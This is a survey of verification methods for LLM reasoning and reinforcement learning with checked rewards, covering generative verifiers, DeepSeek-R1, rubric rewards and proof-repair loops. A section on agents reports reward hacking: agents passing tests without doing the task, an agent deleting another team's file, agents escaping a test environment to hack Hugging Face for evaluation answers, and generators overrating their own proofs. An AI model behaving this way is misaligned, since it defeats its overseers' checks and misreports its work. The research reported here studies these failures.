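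The generator can also use a verifier's written analysis to revise its answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B averaged 48.9% on four sets of mathematics problems. After three rounds of revision, it reached 55.4% with GenPRM's comments and 50.8% with its own.

### Checking or solving again

Writing out the reasoning takes extra computation. GenRM matched the scalar verifier's best-of-32 result on MATH-500 with about five solutions per problem, 6.4 times fewer. But at 32 analyses per solution, that is about 160 analyses per problem, and an analysis can be longer than the solution it checks. The same computation could have been used to generate more solutions and take a majority vote.

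Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses directly. If a system writes $S$ solutions and checks each one $V$ times, and a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V).$$

The fine-tuned verifiers had $\lambda = 2$, so eight solutions with 32 checks each took as much computation as 520 solutions with no checks. The table shows how much more computation generative verification needed to match the best result from voting, and what it gained with a larger compute budget. The model that wrote the solutions, or a fine-tuned copy of it, also checked them.

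| Model | Problems | To equal voting | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 3.8% at 128× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double at 256× |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 5.4% at 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% at 64× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | GPQA | – | 2.5% at 256× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% at 16× |

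Voting performed better at small compute budgets in every case. It stops improving at around 128 solutions, and checking becomes the better use of computation only beyond that point. The gains are also small in absolute terms. The MATH tests used 128 problems and the GPQA test used 64, so a 2.5% gain on GPQA is one or two questions.

Some results favour verification. On the hardest MATH problems, it improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms. A fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less computation than a prompted one to reach the same accuracy, so better verifiers should lower the break-even point. The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged verification, because Singhi and colleagues chose solutions by best-of-N. Weighted voting, which usually does better, might have narrowed the gap at small budgets.

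When solutions were verified, the best number of solutions to generate grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$, where $C$ is the available computation. With ten times the computation, the best split should therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, pressed the objection from another side. They trained a scalar verifier with 1.5 billion parameters and combined its scores with voting. One of their rules picks the answer $a$ with the highest value of

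$$\bar{r}_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1},$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the average score of the $n_a$ solutions that reached $a$, $N$ is the total number of solutions and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The second term penalises answers with few solutions behind them. For the five solutions to Maya's problem, the answer 7 gets 0.46 and the answer 9 gets 0.23.

With 32 solutions per problem, this rule solved 69.1% of AIME 2025 problems, compared with 66.6% for plain voting and 60.8% for best-of-N using the same scores. Scoring added 2% to the computation. Checking the 32 solutions once with *Heimdall* (2025), the generative verifier in the comparison, took over 50% more computation than writing them. Writing the solutions took 24 minutes, computing the scalar scores took less than two seconds, and two rounds of checks by Heimdall took 57 minutes.

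With two checks per solution, Heimdall performed better only when the total compute exceeded that needed to write about 35 solutions. Part of the difference in compute comes from Heimdall's size of 32 billion parameters. A smaller generative verifier would have needed less compute but might have been less accurate.

When the generator and the verifier are different models, the larger model can use fewer tokens checking solutions than solving the problems itself. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used GPT-4o to check solutions from the much smaller Qwen3-4B and got the same accuracy as when GPT-4o solved the problems. GPT-4o used 193 tokens per prompt as a verifier and 483 as a solver. This can save money for a developer who runs the small model cheaply and pays for the large one by the token.

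### When there is no vote to take

Voting can't choose among computer programs, because two correct ones rarely have the same text. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, therefore looked for a better way to check solutions to programming and mathematical problems. They found that models were poor at scoring their own solutions one at a time, because a 7 in one analysis may not mean the same as a 7 in another. The models were much better at comparing two solutions side by side.

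In V1, the model reads two solutions at a time and rates each from 1 to 10. A win counts for more if the ratings are far apart, so 9 against 3 has six times the weight of 6 against 5. Comparing all pairs of 16 solutions would take 120 calls. V1 uses between 16 and 48, and after the first pairings it matches solutions with similar records, as a chess tournament does. It solved up to 10% more problems than scoring solutions one at a time, and it stayed ahead when both methods had the same number of calls. However, Singh and colleagues counted calls, not tokens, and a call that compares two solutions has more input tokens than a call that scores one.

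They also trained a single model both to solve problems and to compare solutions, so that its judgement would keep up as its solutions changed. With several samples per problem, its results were 7–9% better than those from ordinary reinforcement learning or from joint training that scored solutions one at a time.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) extended written checks to agents in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without further training. A judge that reports only its most likely score often gives two attempts the same mark, as happened in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. They instead averaged all 20 possible scores, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model assigns a 60% probability to 15 and 40% to 16, the attempt gets 15.4. With this finer scale, the successful attempt scored higher in 77.5% of pairs, up from 73.1%. Repeated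 checks and separate criteria helped by similar amounts.

More checking has a limit, though. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had two open models judge their own solutions to mathematics, programming and puzzle problems. For a wrong solution and a right one, let $p$ be the probability that the procedure ranks the wrong one at least as high. They split this error into two parts:

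$$p = p^2 + p(1-p).$$

A verifier's error has two parts, squared bias and variance. The variance is large when the ranking changes from one run to the next, and averaging more checks reduces it. Averaging doesn't reduce the bias. If a model nearly always ranks the wrong solution higher, more checks only make that wrong ranking more consistent.

As they used more compute, the variance kept falling, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. They estimate that with very large amounts of compute, bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining error. Their own method, which scores solutions in random groups of four, scored 2 to 7 points higher than the best competing method on mathematics and puzzles, often with less compute. It still scored an average of 14.3 points below a perfect choice among the 128 solutions.

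### Summaries and expert labels

A model that keeps making the same mistake needs new information, which people can provide. By December 2025, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) had returned to expert labels in *OPV*. Generators were by then writing traces full of false starts and abandoned ideas, which are slow for people to read and hard for step checkers to assess. So another language model first summarizes the trace as a short series of steps that lead to the answer. The Outcome-based Process Verifier (OPV) then identifies the first wrong step in the summary, if there is one, and explains the error.

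To decide which solutions the experts should read, the researchers had OPV check each one several times and measured how often it gave its most common verdict. If eight checks name step 3 four times, step 5 twice and no error twice, the consistency is 0.5. Experts labeled the solutions with low consistency, and the researchers used those labels to train the next version. They also sent the experts a small share of solutions with high consistency, because a mistake that OPV makes every time would otherwise never reach an expert. They collected over 40,000 expert annotations in all.

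Experts gave the position of the error and a brief reason, but not a full analysis. The researchers therefore sampled analyses from OPV and other strong models and trained on those that identified the right step. An analysis can identify the right step for the wrong reason, so some developers of proof graders train a second checker to assess the analysis itself. The OPV researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of −1 for accepting a flawed solution or rejecting a sound one. If OPV correctly found a solution flawed but was $d$ steps off, the reward was $\lambda^d$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so near misses received partial reward.

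On 2,200 held-out solutions from the expert-labelled set, the 32-billion-parameter OPV scored 83.1 ($F_1$) at telling sound solutions from flawed ones. Its base model scored 75.5, and Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview scored 76.3. OPV had no such lead on ProcessBench, where several models scored about 94 and the open model gpt-oss-120b was better at finding the exact step where a solution went wrong. The ProcessBench solutions come from older models and contain more obvious errors, but OPV also had an advantage on its own test because it had learned from the same annotation process.

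OPV also improved the choice of answers. When a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote 64 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem, weighted voting with OPV reached 73.3%, 6.7 points above plain voting. OPV checked each solution 64 times, for 4,096 checks per problem, and Wu and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal computation.

A verifier that needs this much compute is better suited to checking datasets, because each solution needs checking only once and developers can then train on it many times. The researchers ran OPV on 674,000 mathematical solutions from a public training set filtered only by final answer. OPV flagged 53,700 of them in at least six of eight checks. Experts read 50 of the flagged solutions and confirmed 88% of the verdicts, which implies that at least 7% of the set reached an accepted answer through faulty reasoning. Two of the six false alarms came from poor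 summaries that introduced gaps into correct solutions.

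## 2025–2026: Training on checked final answers, and its limits

Developers had again put final-answer checks at the centre of training by the time Wu and colleagues ran OPV on that public training set. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a rule-based checker compares each answer with a key, or runs tests on a program, and the result is the generator's reward. Zelikman and colleagues had used such checks to filter training examples for STaR in 2022. In January 2025 DeepSeek used them on a far larger scale and released its training method and models. Four months earlier, OpenAI had released o1, the first of the models trained to reason at length, without publishing its training method.

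In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two models. They trained the more experimental one, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a 671-billion-parameter model that had only learned to predict text. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions because they suspected that imitating people would limit the approaches the model tried.

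### Two rules and a group average

The reward had two parts with equal weight. An accuracy reward went to solutions with the right answer. In mathematics, the model had to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that the checking program could find it. In programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared tests. A format reward went to solutions that enclosed their reasoning in a pair of markers.

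To turn these rewards into a training signal, the team used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the same company. PPO, the older standard, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and that network is usually about as large as the generator. GRPO needs no such network. It compares each reward $r_i$ with the average for its group of $G$ solutions, as in the earlier example, and divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards:

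$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{std}(r)}, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and std is the standard deviation. Here are four attempts at Maya's problem, if each part of the reward is worth 1:

| Attempt | Accuracy | Format | Total | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 7, uses the markers | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.73 |
| Answers 7, omits the markers | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 |
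| Answers 9, uses the markers | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 |
| Answers 8, uses the markers | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 |

The update makes every token of the first attempt more likely and every token of the others less likely, including the second attempt's correct arithmetic. Once the model always uses the markers, the format reward is the same for the whole group and cancels out. If a share $p$ of the group is then right, each right solution gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. In a group of 16, a single success gets 3.87, but if 15 succeed, each gets 0.26, so a success counts more when it is rarer. The method also limits how far one update can move the generator and penalises drift from a recent copy of it.

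Each update in R1-Zero's training used 16 solutions to each of 32 problems. Over 10,400 updates, programs graded all of the roughly 5.3 million solutions. By comparison, people had labelled 75,000 solutions for the PRM800K dataset.

### What the training achieved

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 with a single answer per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting over 16 samples raised it to 86.7%. The solutions also grew longer, and in more of them the model revisited earlier steps or tried a different approach, although neither rule rewarded this.

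The same recipe did much less for smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team's longer account, reports that early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME results. Size doesn't fully explain this, because Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's conventionally tuned version. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% with reinforcement learning and 72.6% after fine-tuning on solutions sampled from R1.

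R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the model it released for general use, DeepSeek began with thousands of more readable examples and alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. It added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. It also used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, so R1 itself was not trained on rules alone. The two models compare as follows:

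| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions (%) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, quality of general responses (%) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

The extra stages helped greatly with programming and general responses. In mathematics, R1-Zero was already nearly as good with the two rules alone.

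### Why DeepSeek left out step rewards

DeepSeek had used step rewards a year earlier. In *DeepSeekMath* the rewards came from a learned model that the researchers had trained in the same way as *Math-Shepherd*. They tried GRPO with one score per solution and with one score per step. In the step version, they compared every step's score with all the step scores in the group, and each token's value was the sum of these relative scores from that point on:

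$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{\text{steps ending at or after } t} \frac{r_{\text{step}} - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where $R$ is the set of all step scores in the group. Tested on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the step version did better. The researchers also tried retraining the reward model as the generator improved, mixing in 10% of the older data.

For R1, the team tried PRMs again and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three reasons:

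- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to decide whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough of them.
- A generator in long training learns to exploit a learned reward model. Retraining the reward model takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

The team still found PRMs good for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but concluded that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit didn't justify the extra computation. They presented this as their own failure and said it didn't mean the approach couldn't work.

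The third reason, reward hacking, probably explains most of the change since 2024. A model needs many updates to learn to exploit a reward model, and R1-Zero's training was very long. The R1 team had seen the problem with their own helpfulness reward. They used it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage, because more updates risked raising scores without improving responses. The other two reasons apply less to methods that need no step labels, such as the implicit PRM that Cui and colleagues retrained during each run. Process advantage verifiers had also produced larger gains than the PRMs of 2023, though on much smaller models than R1.

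### Right answers that a program rejects

A rule-based checker gives the generator little to exploit, but it has to recognise a right answer in whatever form it comes. Even in mathematics, where answers are relatively uniform, such checkers reject some correct ones. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, tested checkers on a wider range. They collected 1,000 questions from 41 sources, each with a reference answer, one right solution and one wrong one. At least two people judged every solution. The rule-based tool was math-verify, a widely used program that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equal. The others were language models that compared each solution with the reference. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

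| Checker | Numbers | Formulas | Multiple choice | Text | All | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 83.6 | 72.0 | 19.4 | 8.6 | 45.9 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.2 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 79.6 | 81.1 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 94.0 | 99.0 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 93.2 | 72.6 |

Math-verify's low scores on multiple choice and text should be interpreted with care. Half the solutions are wrong, so a tool that rejected everything would score 50%. Rejecting right answers therefore can't fully explain a score of 8.6%, which presumably includes cases where the tool gave no usable verdict. Math-verify was also built for mathematics, so its results on numbers and formulas are a fairer test. It was wrong about one time in six on numbers and more than one time in four on formulas.

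The hard set contains 1,000 answers on which five strong language models had split three to two. People found that 709 of the answers were wrong, so rejecting every answer would score 70.9%. Only four of the 17 language models beat that score, each by less than two percentage points. Yan and colleagues note that larger models tend to err by accepting wrong answers.

In group-based training, if two solutions in a group are correct but the checker accepts only one, the update makes the other less likely. If the checker rejects both and the rest are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group.

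### Tests that an agent can pass without doing the task

When a model is trained to write programs, the reward usually comes from tests that cover only some of the possible inputs. A program that looks up the expected outputs can pass without solving the problem. This matters more for agents, which can read files, change settings and sometimes access the tests.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Rejecting cheats didn't stop them from spreading. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat, 34% cheated too when an AI reviewer had rejected it, and 94% did when the reviewer had accepted it. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat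 were also more likely to cheat on a new problem (70% compared with 32%).

Rates vary enormously between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, gives its figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash:

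| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan's figures cover gaming a test, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The figures don't show how much of this behaviour comes from training on checked results, but they do show that a developer can get the rate close to zero, at least in these scenarios.

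InternetUA also describes a more serious case from July 2026, in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The outlet adds that in August Anthropic published research in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

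Government testers have the same problem with their own evaluations. NIST, the American standards agency, found agents solving benchmark tasks with information they weren't supposed to have, and people confirmed each case it reported. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a language model read the record of each run and flag actions that break the rules or fall outside the task. Both agencies warn that their tools may miss cases, and AISI calls its counts lower bounds.

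### Learned answer checkers

A language model given the reference answer can handle many answer forms that a fixed program cannot. Yan and colleagues report that the developers of Seed1.5-Thinking, a reasoning model from ByteDance, chose a model-based reward for this reason. On Yan and colleagues' standard cases, Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, judged 90.0% correctly with the reference answer and 74.0% without it. But the judge has to write text for every solution, which can take about as much computation as generating the solution, so developers want a small judge.

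Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, built a family of small checkers for this purpose. They collected over 1.3 million solutions from more than 50 models on 15 datasets and looked for the ones that were hard to judge:

1. Three Qwen models judged each solution. If they agreed, the researchers discarded it as too easy.
2. DeepSeek-V3 judged the rest several times with different instructions. Cases with a consistent verdict became training data.
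3. People labelled what remained, and most of the valuable cases went into a test set, VerifierBench.

The labels are correct, incorrect and invalid. The invalid label covers solutions that stop midway or repeat themselves endlessly, and questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer. Without this label, a faulty question would count against the model that answered it.

Experts then reviewed 5,000 judgements and noted why the wrong ones had failed, identifying more than 20 common types of error. Some arise because equality with the reference answer is the wrong standard. If a problem says to simplify 6/8, the answer "6/8" equals 3/4 but doesn't do what the problem asks. If the reference lists several acceptable answers, a solution needs only one of them. The researchers wrote templates to produce more training cases of each type. They also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite reference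 answers in up to three equivalent forms, checked the rewrites with an algebra program, and varied the wording of the instructions.

A checker like this rejects fewer right answers, but it still checks only the answer, so it misses nearly all lucky guesses, as CompassVerifier's results on the *PRIME* benchmark showed.

### From answer keys to rubrics

Many science questions have short answers, so RLVR applies to them directly. Training on mathematics may also help with them. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on different subjects. Training on mathematics answers raised the model's score on GPQA Diamond from 42.7% to 58.5%, while training on science questions raised it to 53.8%. According to the paper, mathematics probably helped more because the test depends more on logic and calculation than on scientific knowledge.

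When an answer is a phrase or a sentence, a language model can compare it with an expert's reference answer. The DeepSeek team found this method about as resistant to exploitation as fixed rules, but it generalized poorly to long-form writing, where no single reference covers all the good responses.

A rubric replaces the reference with a list of criteria for the particular question. A language model decides whether the response meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

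$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. Suppose someone with chest pain asks whether to wait until morning. The rubric might give 5 points for advising them to call an ambulance, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for not suggesting a dose of prescription medicine. A response that meets the first and last criteria earns 0.7.

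In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in medicine and science. They had a language model write the rubrics, guided by reference answers, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, their best version scored roughly 30% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a single overall rating from a judge. The judge was a language model in both cases, so the gain came from giving it specific criteria.

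For open-ended writing, DeepSeek used a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses to predict which of two is better. The final stage of R1's training, which included the 400 updates with this reward, raised its AlpacaEval score from 62.1% to 87.6%. AlpacaEval also uses a language model as the judge, so some of the gain may reflect such judges' preferences. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that a reward becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. If a generator and its evaluator both keep changing, they can adapt to each other without the results improving by any outside standard.

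### Are right answers enough?

There is a good argument that answer rewards teach sound reasoning without anyone checking it. Suppose a share $q$ of a group's solutions reason soundly. Let $a$ be the probability that a sound solution reaches the right answer and $b$ the probability that a flawed one does. The average reward is $qa + (1-q)b$, so compared with the average, the two kinds of solution earn

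$$\text{sound: } (1-q)(a-b), \qquad \text{flawed: } -q(a-b).$$

Training on checked final answers makes sound reasoning more common if sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to reach a correct answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They also had a language model judge the reasoning traces, and found that models rewarded only for correct final answers produced sound reasoning more often.

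How strongly training favours sound reasoning depends on $a - b$. With $q = 0.5$ and $a = 0.9$, sound solutions earn 0.40 more reward than average if flawed ones succeed 10% of the time ($b = 0.1$), but only 0.10 more if flawed ones succeed 70% of the time ($b = 0.7$). Flawed reasoning rarely reaches an answer like 143 by accident, but it is right much more often on multiple-choice questions and on problems where a pattern from a few small cases happens to give the right number.

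The evidence favours answer rewards for getting more right answers, with step scores as a modest addition. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) compares plain GRPO, which uses answer rewards alone, with a version that also supervises the steps. In one set of results, plain GRPO raised the average over four tests by 25.1 points, to 41.0%, and step supervision added another 2.6. In a second set, the gains were 29.9 and 1.1 points. The step version also produced solutions 11% to 14% shorter. However, S-GRPO, another method with step supervision, scored below plain GRPO in both sets, so how the steps are scored matters.

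These tests check only final answers, so they can't show whether the reasoning is sound. *To Mix or To Merge* reports that reinforcement learning on five subjects together raised the Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 56.0% to 81.2%, but severely degraded its ability to verify the reasoning process.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, which counted lucky answers from leading models, also trained a generator with a reward that scored each whole solution against a rubric for its problem. This reduced miracle steps, which are sudden jumps to the right answer without a valid derivation, by 71%. The generator also did better than one trained on answers alone. This is the most direct evidence that answer rewards leave flaws that a different reward can reduce.

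Proofs expose such flaws because a grader has to read the argument. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave leading reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the contest, and experts graded the proofs. DeepSeek-R1, which solves about 80% of AIME 2024 problems, earned less than 5% of the available points. Most other models did no better, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about 25%. The gap reflects difficulty as well as rigour, because Olympiad problems are much harder than AIME problems.

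But some of the mistakes seem to come from training on final answers. The models often checked a pattern in a few small cases and then assumed that it always held, which is a good way to find a numerical answer but doesn't prove a theorem. Many also ended with a boxed answer, even when the problem asked only for a proof.

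## 2025–2026: Systems that generate, check and repair proofs

Every attempt to prove a statement ends with that same statement, so comparing final answers with a key can't separate sound proofs from flawed ones. The rule-based checkers used in RLVR therefore can't grade proofs. Final answers also can't provide training labels for proof verifiers, although they did for earlier generative verifiers such as GenRM. A proof verifier has to judge the whole argument, including whether anything is missing.

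Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained on final answers often called a proof valid when it contained obvious logical flaws. From mid-2025, developers built systems that write many proofs, criticise them, and use the criticism to write better ones.

### Why one check is not enough

Generators rarely write correct proofs of hard problems, so most of the proofs that even a good verifier accepts may be wrong. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 proofs, of which 10 are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 5% of the wrong ones. On average, the verifier accepts 9 correct proofs and 49.5 wrong ones, so about 15% of the accepted proofs are correct.

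A second check with the same error rates helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Each check then multiplies the odds that an accepted proof is right by 0.9/0.05 = 18. After $k$ checks,

$$\frac{\text{right proofs accepted}}{\text{wrong proofs accepted}} = \frac{10}{990}\left(\frac{0.9}{0.05}\right)^k ,$$

which gives 77% right after two checks and 98% after three.

Verifiers built from similar models tend to miss the same errors, though. Suppose that 2% of the wrong proofs contain a flaw that no check ever notices, and that each check still accepts 5% of wrong proofs overall:

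| Checks passed | Right proofs left | Wrong proofs left, independent errors | Share right | Wrong proofs left, shared blind spot | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 49.5 | 15% | 49.5 | 15% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% | 20.7 | 28% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 0.1 | 98% | 19.8 | 27% |

When the checker has the blind spot, the third check makes the results slightly worse. It rejects another tenth of the correct proofs but almost none of the incorrect ones, because nearly all the incorrect proofs that remain contain the flaw it can't detect.

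### Writing bug reports

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students, sets six problems worth seven points each. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, tried the 2025 problems with three existing models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. They didn't train the models further or give them tools. They wrote instructions that had a model solve, check and repair in turn:

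1. The model writes a solution, under instructions to value rigour and to claim only what it can prove.
2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
3. Acting as a verifier, it checks every step and writes a bug report.
4. It may also review the report and delete complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution using the report, then goes back to step 3.
6. The system accepts a solution that passes five checks out of five, and rejects one if serious faults persist.

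Step 2 works around a limit on reasoning length. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and its first attempt almost always used them all. A second request allowed up to 32,768 more.

The bug report separates critical errors, such as a false statement or an invalid inference, from justification gaps, where a conclusion may be true but the argument for it is incomplete. After a critical error, the verifier skips everything that depends on it but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases of a proof by cases. After a gap, it assumes the conclusion is true and continues checking. A single report can therefore list several faults to fix in the next revision. If the model disagrees with a complaint, the instructions encourage it to reword the passage anyway to avoid another misreading.

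The five final checks guard against errors that the verifier catches only some of the time. An error that it catches in 60% of checks would get past all five about 1% of the time ($0.4^5$).

The system solved five of the six problems with each of the three models. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, had earlier tested the same models by having them write 32 solutions and pick the best. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the repairs, because Huang and Yang ran their loop repeatedly and didn't give the two methods the same amount of computation.

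They also didn't measure the verifier's error rates. From long use, they thought it seldom missed a critical error but sometimes flagged gaps that no mathematician would mind. The best evidence for the method is MathArena's own test on a 2025 contest for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 human participants. With the loop, it scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third.

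Other researchers soon reused the method. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) includes a judging prompt with the same core instructions. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) follows the same loop when its model solves problems, and also trains the model on this kind of repair. It uses DeepSeekMath-V2 as the judge for the training rewards.

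### Checking whether the reported faults are real

Shao and colleagues, at DeepSeek, trained a verifier for proofs instead of relying on instructions. They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then graded a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and then grade it. If the mathematicians' grade is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the reward for a response in the right format is

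$$1 - |s' - s|.$$

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a proof a 0 earns the full amount even if the faults it lists don't exist. In a repair loop, the generator would then rewrite sound steps and leave the real mistake alone.

The team therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses as well, and trained a second verifier on those grades. This meta-verifier judges whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the grade. Multiplying the reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. The team used the meta-verifier's scores both in the reward and to measure the improvement, so part of the rise may reflect the meta-verifier's biases.

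The verifier's grade then served as the reward for training a generator. Shao and colleagues noticed that when the generator assessed its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward to cover the self-assessment too:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)\,m .$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's grade for the proof, $s'$ is the grade the generator gives itself, and $m$ is a meta-verification score for the generator's analysis of its own proof. These are the highest rewards available in five cases:

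| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator receives a higher reward for accurately reporting a failed proof than for falsely claiming success, and a far higher reward for a correct proof. It therefore gets the highest reward by finding and fixing errors in its proof before it finishes.

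As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot and human grading became slower. The team automated the grading by sampling many analyses of each proof and having the meta-verifier vote on every reported fault. A proof got the lowest grade that any analysis gave it, provided enough analyses with that grade survived the vote. If no reported fault survived, the proof got the top grade of 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. However, repeated analyses can all miss the same flaw, in which case the proof gets a 1 and the next verifier learns to accept that flaw.

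For contest problems, the finished model starts by writing 64 proofs and analysing each one 64 times. It then takes the 64 proofs with the best average grades, pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that report faults, and writes a revised proof from every pair. It repeats this process until one proof passes all 64 checks or it has completed 16 rounds.

Passing all 64 checks is a demanding standard. A flaw that the verifier detects only 5% of the time would survive all 64 about 4% of the time. But if the verifier raised a false alarm in just 1% of its checks on a sound proof, that proof would fail at least one check nearly half the time. The standard is practical only if false alarms are rare, and the meta-verifier was meant to keep them rare.

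Mathematicians graded the best proof for each problem:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
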